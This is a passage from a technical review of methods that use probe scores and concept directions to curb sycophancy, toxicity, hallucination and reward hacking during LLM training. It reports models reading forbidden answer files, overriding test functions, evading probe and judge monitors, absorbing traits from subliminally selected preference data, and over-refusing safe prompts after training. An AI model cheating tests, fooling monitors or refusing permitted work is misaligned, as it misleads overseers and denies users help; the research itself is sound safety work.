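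The test set is also small, with 25 patients in each group. One patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, so a small lead over balanced training is weak evidence of a real difference. Balanced training is only slightly better than guessing in the worst group. The penalty removed much of the shortcut's harm, but the resulting classifier would be of no use in a clinic.

### Penalties for language models

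None of these experiments planted a perfectly predictive cue in text and then penalized a language model's reliance on it. Such a test would be harder to build than with images, because researchers can easily put a bird on a different background, but changing whether a response flatters the user usually also changes its wording, length and content. The early work on language models instead penalized expression of the unwanted trait.

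Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's activations to detect sycophantic answers and subtracted λ times its score from the reward. They set λ so that the sycophancy term varied about three quarters as much as the original reward. A separate language model wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and they selected the highest-scoring comment under each version of the reward. The prompts sometimes said that the user liked or disliked the poem, and they measured how much this changed the tone of the selected comment. Choosing from more candidates increased the effect of the user's opinion under the original reward but reduced it under the modified one.

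The experiment did not update the language model's weights, so it shows only that a probe score can help choose among finished answers.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Gemma-3-1B, a small base model. They had it respond to toxic comments from online discussions and used a text classifier to label which responses were toxic. They then fitted probes to the model's average activations over the response tokens at layer 20. Toxicity is a useful test case because a text classifier can check the result, but this also means a developer hardly needs a probe to detect it.

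In the DPO experiment, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The response with the lowest probe score became the chosen one, and the one with the highest score became the rejected one. The DPO loss stayed the same, so the probe only labelled the pairs and no gradient passed through it. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and to 15% with the average of ten. When the text classifier chose the pairs instead, the share fell to 11%.

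The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it also judged the final responses. The gap between 14% and 11% is also just three responses out of 100 test prompts, with one training run per method. The experiment shows that probe labels can teach a model to be less toxic, but not whether they are worse than labels from the text.

In the SFT experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to imitate 10,000 toxic comments and added λ times the probe's estimated probability of toxicity directly to the loss. They kept the probe's weights fixed and let gradients flow through it into the model's activations. Training without the penalty raised the toxicity rate from 22% to 38%. With the penalty, the rate rose to 35%, whether they used one probe or ten.

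That difference is again only three responses. A stronger penalty did not reliably help either. In a separate comparison that used ten probes in turn, the toxicity rate was 40% without a penalty and 37%, 36%, 32% and 34% as λ rose from 1 to 1,000. Averaging the ten probes instead gave rates between 36% and 42%, with no clear trend.

The design of the loss may explain why the effect was so small. The training text was fixed and toxic, so the ordinary loss kept making toxic words more likely, while the penalty could act only through the activations. The model could lower the probe's score without writing differently. Wehner and Fritz also applied the probe to comments written by people, although they had fitted it to the model's own responses. In the DPO experiment, by contrast, the preference labels directly rewarded less toxic text.

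Neither method noticeably harmed the model's predictions of ordinary Wikipedia text. Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy. They did not test traits such as deception, where the text alone may not reveal the problem and a probe would be more useful.

### Giving a concept a known place from the start

All of these penalties depend on finding a concept's direction in a model that has already learned the concept. A loss term added early in training can instead assign the concept a place before the model learns it.

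Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried this with tiny networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and reconstruct it. They scaled each compressed vector z to length 1 and chose a direction v for red before training. For examples labelled red, they added a loss proportional to 1 − ⟨z, v⟩, which is zero when z points along v. A second term kept different colours from crowding together. The method worked with about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064.

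After training, removing the red direction from the activations raised the squared error for red from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the network produced mid-grey instead. The other colours tested were unaffected. But permanently deleting the weights for the red dimension also ruined the network's output for cyan, because nothing had kept other colours out of that dimension. Adding a loss that pushed all examples away from it, while still drawing the labelled red ones in, prevented this. Each result comes from the most selective of 60 runs. A colour has only three input values, so the result may not carry over to concepts that overlap in language.

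*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) used concept losses throughout the pretraining of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs that learns by filling in masked tokens. An automated system first labelled 1.2 trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the output layer, the model splits its activation into a part built from these named concepts, a part built from unnamed concepts that it learns on its own, and a remainder. The output layer is linear, so each part adds its own exact amount to the score of every possible token.

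Three losses are added to the ordinary loss. The concept loss trains the model to predict which named concepts appear in a passage. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its per-token estimates into the probability that at least one token shows the concept. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the combined probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed part to represent whatever the named concepts leave out, which keeps the remainder small. The independence loss penalizes correlation between the named and unnamed parts so that they do not carry the same information.

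Madsen and colleagues found that these additions slightly reduced performance in smaller models spanning a thousandfold range of compute, and that the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also used different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept losses. About 88% of the magnitude of Steerling-8B's token scores came from the concept parts rather than the remainder, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts, whose meaning nobody had specified.

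Keeping the parts separate proved difficult late in pretraining. The independence loss rose sharply in the final third, which had not happened in the small-scale trials the team used to choose the settings. The team attributes the rise to two schedules reaching difficult settings at the same time, so that the model was seeing heavily masked text while relying more on its own concept predictions and less on the correct labels. A late checkpoint also did not respond reliably when the team tried to steer it with its named concepts, which they attribute partly to never having included steering in training.

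## Reinforcement-learning experiments: probe scores in the reward

A probe penalty had little effect in Wehner and Fritz's supervised experiment, where the training text was fixed. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own responses, so a probe score in the reward can change which responses become more likely. Training favours any text that scores well, including text the developer did not anticipate.

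### The loop

In each update, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt. A reader network processes each response, and a probe or concept direction converts the network's activations at a chosen layer into a score. The training software combines this score with any task reward and updates the policy using the total. As usual with rewards, no gradient passes through the score.

A developer has to decide which model's activations to probe and how to use the probe score in the reward. The developer can probe the policy, which has already computed its activations, or a frozen model, which needs an extra forward pass over every response. The score can be subtracted from a task reward, multiplied by other ratings, or used as the entire reward.

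### RLFR: rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used this loop to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. They call the method RLFR, for reinforcement learning from feature rewards. Fact-checking every claim in every sampled response throughout training would cost too much, because it requires a strong model with web search. They therefore paid for fact-checking once, trained probes to reproduce the verdicts, and used the probes during training.

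The prompts came from Longfact++, about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and looked each one up. It also graded attempts to repair false claims. Prasad and colleagues used these labels to train four probes on the original Gemma's activations. The resulting system works as follows:

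1. A localization probe predicts, at each token, whether the token belongs to the same claim as the one before. This divides the answer into separate claims.
2. A classification probe reads the activations across a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is false. Its AUROC on held-out answers was 0.94.
3. If the estimate is high enough, the software opens a separate context and asks the policy to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and to write the text that does so.
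4. A retraction probe scores retractions and a correction probe scores corrections. Both read the text through a frozen copy of the original Gemma.

The reward multiplies the probe score by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. Garbled text therefore earns little reward even if its probe score is high. For example, if all three numbers run from 0 to 1, a correction with a probe score of 0.9 and a legibility rating of 0.2 earns at most 0.18.

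A retraction only requires identifying the error and admitting uncertainty, while a correction also requires supplying the right fact. To keep the policy from producing mostly retractions because they are easier, Prasad and colleagues added a constraint that pushed it toward 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. They trained for 360 steps.

### What the 58% consists of

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. For every 100 false claims the original model makes, the trained policy makes 90 when writing on its own. Inserting its retractions and corrections into the answer as it writes prevents another 35, because later sentences no longer build on the early mistakes and the model may also become more cautious. The retractions and corrections resolve a net 13 of the remaining 55, which leaves 42.

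The trained weights alone give a 10% reduction. The other 48 points require running the probes alongside the model, and the full 58% also depends on sampling 32 interventions for every flagged claim. The system takes a majority vote on whether to correct or retract the claim, then keeps the version with the highest probe score.

Some of the benefit also requires no reinforcement learning. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a company post on the same study, reports a 24.9% reduction from inserting the untrained model's own interventions. The trained policy achieved a 31% reduction when its interventions were left out of the answer, and the untrained model with the probing system did about as well in total. Training therefore appears to account for a little under half of the 58% reduction.

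Missed detections also limit the system, as the probes caught only 56% of the trained policy's hallucinations. Of the detected hallucinations, the policy corrected 22%, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the remaining 42%.

A model can reduce its error count by making fewer claims, so Prasad and colleagues counted them. The trained policy made 63.4 claims per answer on its own, compared with 63.6 for the original. Gemini rated the trained policy's answer better in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons, and scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU. The main weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini, with the same prompts and tools, supplied both the probes' training labels and the final verdicts. If Gemini systematically misjudges some kind of claim, the probes would learn the mistake and it would appear as an improvement in the results. The team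 audited samples by hand to guard against this. They also found that repeated insertions occasionally made an answer incoherent.

### The cost of the reward

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps, not counting the cost of labelling the probes' training data. They estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064 for the same steps, about 90 times as much. According to Goodfire's post, rewards for all 360 steps cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini. The two accounts don't quite match, but the saving is very large in both.

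Gemma itself was also available as a much cheaper judge. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write 256 interventions for each hallucination, then chose among them either by probe score or by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The interventions chosen by probe score succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations apparently contain information about which interventions are good that its written ratings don't reflect. The test involved no training, so it doesn't show how well Gemma's ratings would have worked as a reward.

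### A forbidden file

Fel and colleagues tried a harder case than RLFR, whose reward did not favour hallucination. In their experiment, the task reward itself encourages the unwanted behaviour. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The model reads the numbers from one file and submits expressions. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. The exact target is in a second file, which the prompt tells the model not to open. The reward is 0.8 + 0.2/n for solving the puzzle on attempt n (1.0 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second) and 0 for failing.

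For each response, Fel and colleagues took the highest projection of any token's layer 19 activation onto a direction for prohibited actions. Call this M. They standardized it within the group of 32 responses to the same prompt:

s = (M − group mean of M) / group standard deviation of M

The new reward is r′ = r − λs, where

λ = 0.4 × min(1, σ/σ₀)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the task rewards in the group, and σ₀ is its value at the start of training.

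Suppose a group has four responses. Two peek and solve the puzzle at once, for a reward of 1.0 each. One solves it honestly on the second attempt, for 0.9, and one fails, for 0. Suppose also that M is 3 for the peeking responses and 1 for the other two, so s is +1 and −1 respectively, and that σ is at least σ₀. The rewards change from 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0 to 0.6, 0.6, 1.3 and 0.4. The average is still 0.725, but only the honest solution is now above it. The peeking responses are below it, so the update makes them less likely.

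Scaling λ keeps the penalty in proportion to the task reward, but it also removes the penalty when all the rewards in a group are equal. If every response in a group peeked and solved the puzzle, nothing would discourage peeking, so the penalty has to act before peeking becomes widespread.

Without a penalty, peeking rose from about 15% of responses to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. A penalty along a random direction made no difference. Every version with a real concept direction suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and by the end of training the policies solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. These figures average three runs per method. The reader was either the current policy or a frozen Qwen3.6-35B, a larger, separate model. The direction came from either a probe trained on the base model's permitted and prohibited file accesses or a difference of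 means between synthetic examples of honest and cheating solutions to software tasks.

Dropping the responses that peeked, rather than penalizing them, prevented the takeover in only one of three runs. A penalty makes those responses less likely, but a dropped response contributes nothing to the update, so it doesn't train the policy to avoid peeking.

Fel and colleagues count any solution without peeking as "honest". But the target was always the lowest number in the range, so a policy could also earn the full reward by learning that pattern, and some of the 96% to 98% may come from this shortcut. Opening a file is also easy to detect from the log, and the baselines did not include an ordinary penalty for it. The experiment therefore shows that an internal score can stop this kind of cheating, but not that the developer needs one.

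The effect carried over to a task not used in training. Fel and colleagues gave the policies 512 chess puzzles, with the best move in another forbidden file. The base model peeked in 30% of episodes and solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it peeked in 99% and solved 1% honestly. The policies trained with a penalty peeked in at most 0.4%. They solved 48% to 60% honestly when the penalty used a probe score from their own activations, and 71% when the score came from the frozen model. The two problems have little in common, but both let the model cheat by reading a forbidden file, so the result is evidence of transfer to a closely related situation, not to cheating in general.

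### When the probe supplies the whole reward

In Countdown, the policy was also rewarded for solving puzzles. In an experiment on harmful requests, Fel and colleagues dropped the task reward and used the concept score as the only reward, alongside a KL penalty. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has had little refusal training, and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the refusal direction removed.

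The concept direction was the difference of means between harmful and safe answers. Instead of one number per response, each token received the discounted harm of the text from that point on:

Gₜ = zₜ + γzₜ₊₁ + γ²zₜ₊₂ + …

where zₜ is the harmfulness score at token t. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 2 and γ is 0.5, their penalties are 0.5, 1 and 2. Words that lead into harmful text therefore share some of the blame. Short horizons of one to ten tokens worked best. With a horizon of about 100 tokens, the blame spread over the whole opening of the answer and the policy remained more harmful.

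An automated judge rated the harmfulness of answers to 100 JailbreakBench requests on a scale from 0 to 1. With the frozen copy of the starting model as reader, the average score fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.01 for Llama. When the researchers forced each answer to begin by complying, the averages were still only 0.04 for Mistral and 0.02 for Llama.

The training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. A model that answered nothing would score zero for harm, so Fel and colleagues considered only checkpoints that answered at least 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest and kept 95% of the original scores on capability tests. They picked the least harmful of these. The chosen Mistral checkpoint refused 20% of the safe prompts and the chosen Llama checkpoint refused 14%, compared with 2% for each model before training. Mistral's refusal rate is exactly the permitted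 limit, as one would expect if reducing harm increases refusals. On XSTest prompts not used to choose the checkpoint, Mistral answered 67%, down from 91%, and Llama answered 81%, down from 89%.

Longer training made this worse. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, harmfulness was still 0.01, but the models answered only 40% and 58% of the safe prompts, respectively. Their replies to harmful requests had grown to the 256-token limit and consisted of moralizing monologues or strings of refusal phrases. When asked for a defamatory article about a president, Mistral said it was not a lawyer and condemned illegal activity at length. The policy had learned to write whatever text the frozen reader scored as least harmful. A task reward for useful answers, or a limit on length, might have prevented this.

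### Probe losses and probe rewards

Fel and colleagues borrowed this test from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026). Libon and colleagues also had the policy write its own answers, but they put the probe score in the loss and let gradients flow through it into the policy's activations. At each token, the loss is max(0, 1 + z), where z is positive for text the probe classifies as harmful. The loss reaches zero once every token is on the safe side of the probe's boundary by at least 1.

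When the probe stayed fixed, this loss fell to zero but harmfulness remained above 0.40. The model's activations had moved across the probe's boundary, but the model still complied. Harmfulness fell much further when Libon and colleagues updated the probe on the current model's activations after every step.

The fixed probe's failure is consistent with the frozen reader's success, because Libon and colleagues froze the probe but not the network that produced its input.

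Models trained with the updated probes became safer in odd ways. At the selected checkpoints, at most 1% of their responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Instead, the models changed the subject, appeared to comply without giving usable instructions, or wrote broken text, which was especially common for Mistral. One model responded to a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. A harmfulness probe detects what an answer should avoid but not what a good answer would contain, so training can produce any of these behaviors.

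The same method gave more natural results for honesty. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its beliefs. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and its answers stayed coherent. The model challenged false premises or disclosed information it had previously concealed.

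Fel and colleagues re-ran the updated-probe method under their own rules for choosing checkpoints. Harmfulness was 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama, well above the 0.01 reached with the frozen reader, but the models refused only 2% and 10% of the safe prompts. No strength of the probe loss brought harmfulness below 0.15 within the limits on refusal and capability. They tuned more settings for their own method, which gives it an advantage when only the best checkpoints are compared. However, their method met the limits with harmfulness below 0.1 at nearly every strength they tried, so tuning alone is unlikely to explain the gap. They ran each setting only once.

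They also compared the frozen reader with two methods that use a judge of the text instead of activations. DPO on pairs ranked by the judge reduced Mistral's harmfulness to 0.25, and training the model repeatedly to imitate the least harmful of four samples reduced it to 0.27. Both methods left the model more willing to answer safe prompts. They differ from the frozen reader in training algorithm as well as signal, so the comparison can't show that reading activations is better than reading text.

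### A benchmark of interventions against reward hacking

*Steering RL Training* compares a probe with other monitors inside the same algorithm, using a coding environment with a loophole. Qwen3-4B solves LeetCode problems, and the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model defines its own function with that name, its version replaces the real tests. The model almost never did this before training, but after 200 steps of GRPO without any intervention, it exploited the loophole in 79% of its answers.

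The benchmark pairs several monitors with two ways of handling a flagged answer. One applies a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution, and the other, screening, drops the answer from the update. Each combination had three runs.

The probe was a logistic regression on layer 34, trained on examples of cheating from models that had already learned to exploit such loopholes. When it was used as a penalty, the cheating rate stayed at 0% in all three runs, although the probe classified only 80% of the answers correctly during training. A monitor that used the true labels, with 10% flipped at random, was more accurate but prevented less cheating. One of its three runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%. When the probe was used for screening, one run in three learned the loophole.

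A penalty based on Claude Haiku 4.5's judgements also prevented outbreaks of cheating, because the judge flagged most of the real cheating even though it was right only about half the time. But it also flagged many honest answers, and the trained model learned less programming. Screening with the same judge failed in two of three runs. Inoculation prompting gave modest protection, which varied widely between runs. Across all the monitors, cheating exceeded 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run.

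That one failure came from the size of the penalty. A correct answer earned 3.5 (3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for format), and an incorrect one earned 0.5. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating answers and removes 3 points from each, cheating earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is still more than an honest failure earns. For a model that rarely solves the problems, cheating therefore pays. A penalty of 4 would lower the average to −0.1, but would also do more damage whenever the monitor flagged an honest answer.

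### Ten runs instead of three

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) reported less favourable results for probes in the follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used the same loophole and model, but ran every experiment ten times and trained for twice as many steps. They also trained the main probe on other datasets, without examples of this loophole, and applied it to the policy's own activations. With this probe as a penalty, the model still learned to cheat in most runs, and the final programming score was slightly below the untrained model's.

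The probe's training data probably explain much of the difference. When Wong and colleagues built a probe from cheating answers in three earlier runs, it suppressed cheating again, both in repeats of those runs and in new runs. A developer can get such examples only by letting the model learn the hack once, so the 0% result applies mainly to loopholes that someone has already found.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked during training. Simulated monitors with random errors matched or beat the general probe and a language-model judge even when they were less accurate, because random errors have no pattern for the policy to exploit. When trained against the real probe, the policy first learned forms of cheating that the probe already missed, and only later changed its activations. The policy exploited text judges in a similar way. It added explanations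 after the code, which made the judge more likely to miss the cheating, in 5% of cheating answers without monitoring and 29% with it.

Light penalties did not stop the cheating, but when the penalty was proportional to the probe score and weighted at twice the correctness reward, 40% of the runs ended with the model giving almost only wrong answers. Easier training problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. Every unmonitored run learned to cheat on the hardest set, compared with 60% on the easiest, presumably because honest answers earned rewards more often on easier problems.

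Wong and colleagues then combined what they had learned. They lowered the flagging threshold, used easier problems, and replaced penalties with screening when the monitor was a probe. In a medical chat task whose reward partly favoured agreeing with the patient, the improved probe reduced sycophancy by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without that incentive. An improved text judge did about as well.

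In the third task, writing short biographies, the reward favoured including many facts, and the policy learned to invent them. The improved probe reduced hallucination by only 9 points on this task, compared with 86 points for the best text judge. The probe had caught 68% of the hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the run.

RLFR had much more success with probes for the same problem, but under easier conditions. Its probes were trained on the model's own answers to the same kind of question, a frozen copy of the model did the scoring, and no other part of the reward favored invented facts. Because the two studies differ in all these respects, it is unclear which difference matters most. The reward is a likely candidate, since when inventing facts raises the reward, training keeps pushing the policy toward inventions that the probe misses.

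## Side-by-side comparisons on real preference data

When a method works in one study and fails in another, the cause may be the model, the data or the tuning. To rank entry points, researchers have to test several on the same model and data. Two teams at Goodfire have done this with preference data used to train released models. Bhalla and colleagues tested three groups of behaviours that models learn from Dolci, whose preference set contains 259,922 pairs. Fel and colleagues tested one behaviour, the sycophancy that Olmo 3 picks up during DPO.

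Unlike in the planted-trait experiments, nobody knows which of these pairs teach the unwanted behaviour, and the same pairs also teach useful skills. Both teams therefore compare each method with two reference models: the model before DPO and the model after ordinary DPO. Ideally, a method would match the skills of the model after DPO and show no more of the unwanted behaviour than the model before DPO.

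### Formatting habits

After DPO on Dolci, Llama-3.1-8B formatted its answers more heavily. Bhalla and colleagues tracked its use of bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. A text search can count all five, so the results don't depend on a judge model. Each training run targeted one of these, and the team repeated the experiment with different methods and different signals, including linear probes, differences of means and sparse features.

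They scored a run by how far it brought a habit back to its rate before DPO:

recovery = (DPO rate − new rate) / (DPO rate − SFT rate)

Suppose 20% of responses contain bold text after SFT and 60% do after ordinary DPO. A run that ends at 30% has recovered 30 of the 40 percentage points, or 75%. A figure above 100% means the run went past the SFT rate.

Token filtering and reward shaping had the highest average recovery and reduced OLMES accuracy only slightly, although the choice of signal made a large difference. This average covers only the habits that a run did not target, so for a run aimed at bold text, it measures changes in em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. A high score is desirable if a developer wants plainer answers in general, but it reflects an unwanted side effect if the developer wants fewer emoji and still likes tables.

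Most methods had strong side effects of this kind. A linear probe trained to detect one habit responded to formatting in general, so a token filter that used it reduced all five habits. The same probes did poorly in reward shaping. Sparse features were more selective but reduced formatting less overall. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because an autoencoder splits a habit into narrow features. One feature might respond to bold text in Markdown and another to bold text in LaTeX, so a developer who uses only the first would not reduce bold text in LaTeX. Using more features per habit might fix this, but the developer would have to find them all.

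### Lost refusals

DPO on Dolci also made models comply with more harmful requests. Going back to the SFT model's behaviour would be a poor solution, because that model also refused more harmless requests, including safe ones that sound dangerous. Bhalla and colleagues wanted a model that refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and keeps the accuracy gained from DPO.

They tried this on two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion. They trained the largest model on the Tülu 3 preference data, a mixture of 337,000 pairs, so it tests a second dataset as well as a larger scale. Reward shaping was the only method that produced the desired combination at all consistently across the four models. Adjusting the strength λ also let them choose between more refusals of harmful requests and higher accuracy.

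Reward shaping's advantage over filtering makes sense. A filter can only drop the pairs that reward compliance, while reward shaping with a large enough λ turns a preference for compliance into a preference for refusal.

Of the other two methods, steering helped only after the team applied it to the rejected responses, for the reasons their dose-response test suggested. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the team left it out of the comparison. Its success on the planted traits did not carry over to a behaviour learned from real data. As with the failed prompts for bad medical advice, the prompt may not have made the models much more compliant.

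### Behaviours tied to particular prompts

Some of what Dolci teaches shows up only with certain kinds of prompts. Bhalla and colleagues picked four such behaviours:

- praising the user when asked about speculative physics
- writing fan fiction on taboo subjects
- recognizing which benchmark a test question comes from
- adding web links to answers on sensitive subjects, nearly all of them invented

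GPT-5.5 rated the first two behaviours from 1 to 7. The team tested the third by asking the model to name the source of a benchmark question, and the fourth by counting links. Ordinary DPO strengthened all four.

For each behaviour, the paper reports the best of the interventions tested. It lowered the behaviour on average, but the improvement was statistically reliable only for the invented links. This result is weak because picking the best of several methods already makes success look more likely than it is.

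These behaviours are hard to isolate because each combines a topic with a manner of response. A sycophancy direction also responds to sycophancy about history or cooking, and a physics direction also responds to good physics answers. If the preference pairs contain few sycophantic answers on other topics, training has little data to separate sycophancy from physics. A score for the combination might work better, but these prompt groups are often so small that they would provide few examples for building it.

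Bhalla and colleagues had a related problem with sycophancy in general. Their Llama model already scored high on a suite of existing sycophancy tests after SFT, and DPO changed this only slightly. Reward shaping brought the score back to roughly the SFT level. Increasing λ further reduced accuracy on OLMES without lowering the sycophancy score.

They contrast this with playfulness, which reward shaping could increase. A judge rated the shaped model's playfulness against the ordinary DPO model's, and the rating rose with every increase in λ, while accuracy fell roughly in proportion. The team concludes that its methods work only when the preference data contain enough signal about the concept. The comparison is only suggestive, because they were trying to strengthen playfulness but weaken the other trait.

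### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the signal seems to be missing altogether. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice MMLU questions that every model in the study could answer, then challenged the correct answer. The 11 challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

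For Olmo 3 7B, the rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. The reinforcement learning stage that followed hardly changed it.

Blank and colleagues found no examples in Dolci of models giving in to users, which would have been the obvious explanation. Only 4% of the pairs are conversations with more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in just 11 of those, and the model never abandons a correct answer in any of the 11. A language model rated 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as endorsing the user's view. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was rejected 89% of the time. Taken individually, the pairs should therefore teach a model to agree slightly less.

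The cause appears to be the models that wrote the responses. For about half of Dolci, the Allen Institute used a recipe called delta learning, in which a strong model writes every chosen response, a weak model writes every rejected one, and the student learns from the difference in quality. The strong model was Qwen3-32B and the weak one was Qwen3-0.6B. They also differ in how often they gave in under the same challenges, which was 13.6% of the time for the strong model and 0.6% for the weak one.

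When Blank and colleagues trained only on this half of the data, the student gave in more than a third of the time. When they reversed the labels, so that the weak model's responses were the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%, which confirms the cause. Reversing the labels is not a useful remedy, though, because it also lowered MMLU accuracy from about 58% to 39%. Part of that drop occurred because the model's longer answers hit a length limit.

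The student became far more sycophantic than its stronger teacher. This can happen because DPO learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. If model C writes all the chosen responses and model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), where p_C and p_R are the two models' probabilities for response y. Blank and colleagues approximate the sycophantic part of this reward by ln(s_C/s_R), where s is each model's rate of sycophantic agreement. For the original pair of teachers, this log ratio is ln(13.6/0.6) = 3.1. When Qwen3-14B wrote the rejected responses instead, the log ratio was ln(13.6/5.3) = 0.9, and the student's rate was only 16%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

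Imitating the same chosen responses through SFT raised the rate less than DPO did, to 21%. Six other objectives that contrast good and bad responses raised it at least as much as DPO.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) coined the term "subliminal learning" for when a model picks up a trait from training data that show no sign of it. In their best-known experiment, which the forum post *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback* summarizes, a model learned another model's liking for owls from filtered sequences of numbers.

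Those data were artificial, and the traits did not readily pass between unrelated models. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) instead produced the effect by selecting pairs from an ordinary preference dataset, and it worked even when the teacher and student came from different model families.

Their method, logit-linear selection, starts from a system prompt that describes the trait. For each response, a teacher model computes how much the prompt changes the log probability:

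Δ = log π(response, with the prompt) − log π(response, without it)

A pair's weight is Δ for the chosen response minus Δ for the rejected one, divided by their combined length in tokens. If the prompt raises the chosen response's log probability by 2.0 and the rejected one's by 0.5, and the two responses total 30 tokens, the weight is 1.5/30 = 0.05. Each selected pair can look unrelated to the trait, but DPO on thousands of them repeatedly favours the responses that a model with the trait would be relatively more likely to give. The student ends up behaving as if it had been given the prompt.

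*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a replication with sycophancy and misalignment as the target traits. The researchers used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to select 25,000 pairs from a pool of 740,000, then trained five student models on them, including Olmo 3 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In every student, the target trait was stronger than before training and stronger than after training on random pairs.

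The sycophancy in Olmo 3 is similar, except that nobody selected the pairs to transmit it, and it seems to be spread more evenly across them. Blank and colleagues applied logit-linear selection to the delta-learning half of Dolci. With Olmo 3's own settings, training on the 25,000 highest-weighted pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones. With the original method's settings, the difference was under 3 percentage points. Selection did work on another dataset, Tulu 2.5.

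Filtering failed for the same reason. Blank and colleagues dropped up to 60,000 pairs using Xiao and Aranguri's behaviour-vector method, which had removed most of the harmful compliance from OLMo 2, but this didn't reduce sycophancy. They also found that 75,000 random delta-learning pairs produced the full effect, so a filter that can't find especially bad pairs would have to discard most of the dataset.

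One remedy that requires no internal signal is to choose teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, or to have a judge select responses from many models, as the Allen Institute did for most of the rest of Dolci. Training on the judged part alone gave a sycophancy rate of 21%. In Tülu 3, where all the pairs came from a judged pool, DPO lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues regenerated the Tülu responses with the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%. Changing the source of the responses is probably the first thing to try, but it means paying for new responses and giving up a recipe that developers use because it improves the model.

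### Six methods on the same run

Fel and colleagues kept the delta-learning pairs and looked for a training change to prevent the sycophancy. Their own language-model judge flagged fewer than 1% of the pairs, more often for the rejected response than for the chosen one.

They built a sycophancy direction from the SFT model's activations on pairs of replies to a challenge, one apologizing and changing the answer and the other keeping it. Steering along this direction could move the share of changed answers anywhere from 0% to 90%, so it clearly controls the behaviour. But it was nearly useless for reading the training data. The tokens that activated it most were largely formatting and sentence boundaries, much like those for a random direction. Dropping the 30,000 pairs it ranked highest reduced sycophancy by a small but statistically significant amount.

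To compare methods, they plotted sycophancy against two measures of what the model had learned from DPO: its final loss on the training pairs and its average accuracy on six benchmarks. They also ran ordinary DPO at lower learning rates, which is a good baseline because simply training less can reduce a side effect. These runs formed a line from the SFT model to the DPO model, with sycophancy and useful learning rising together.

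| Method | Result for Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Less sycophancy, but also less learning |
| Data filtering | Close to the lower-learning-rate line |
| Reward shaping | Close to the line |
| Inoculation prompting | Close to the line |
| Preventative steering | Moderately better than the line |
| Reliance penalty (gradient-times-input) | Sycophancy near the SFT level, with nearly all the gains from DPO |

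The readout for the reliance penalty is the preference margin, or how strongly the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one. In the run they document in most detail, Fel and colleagues applied the penalty after the 17th of 32 layers, using both responses in each pair. They recomputed the direction every 10 steps over 975 steps.

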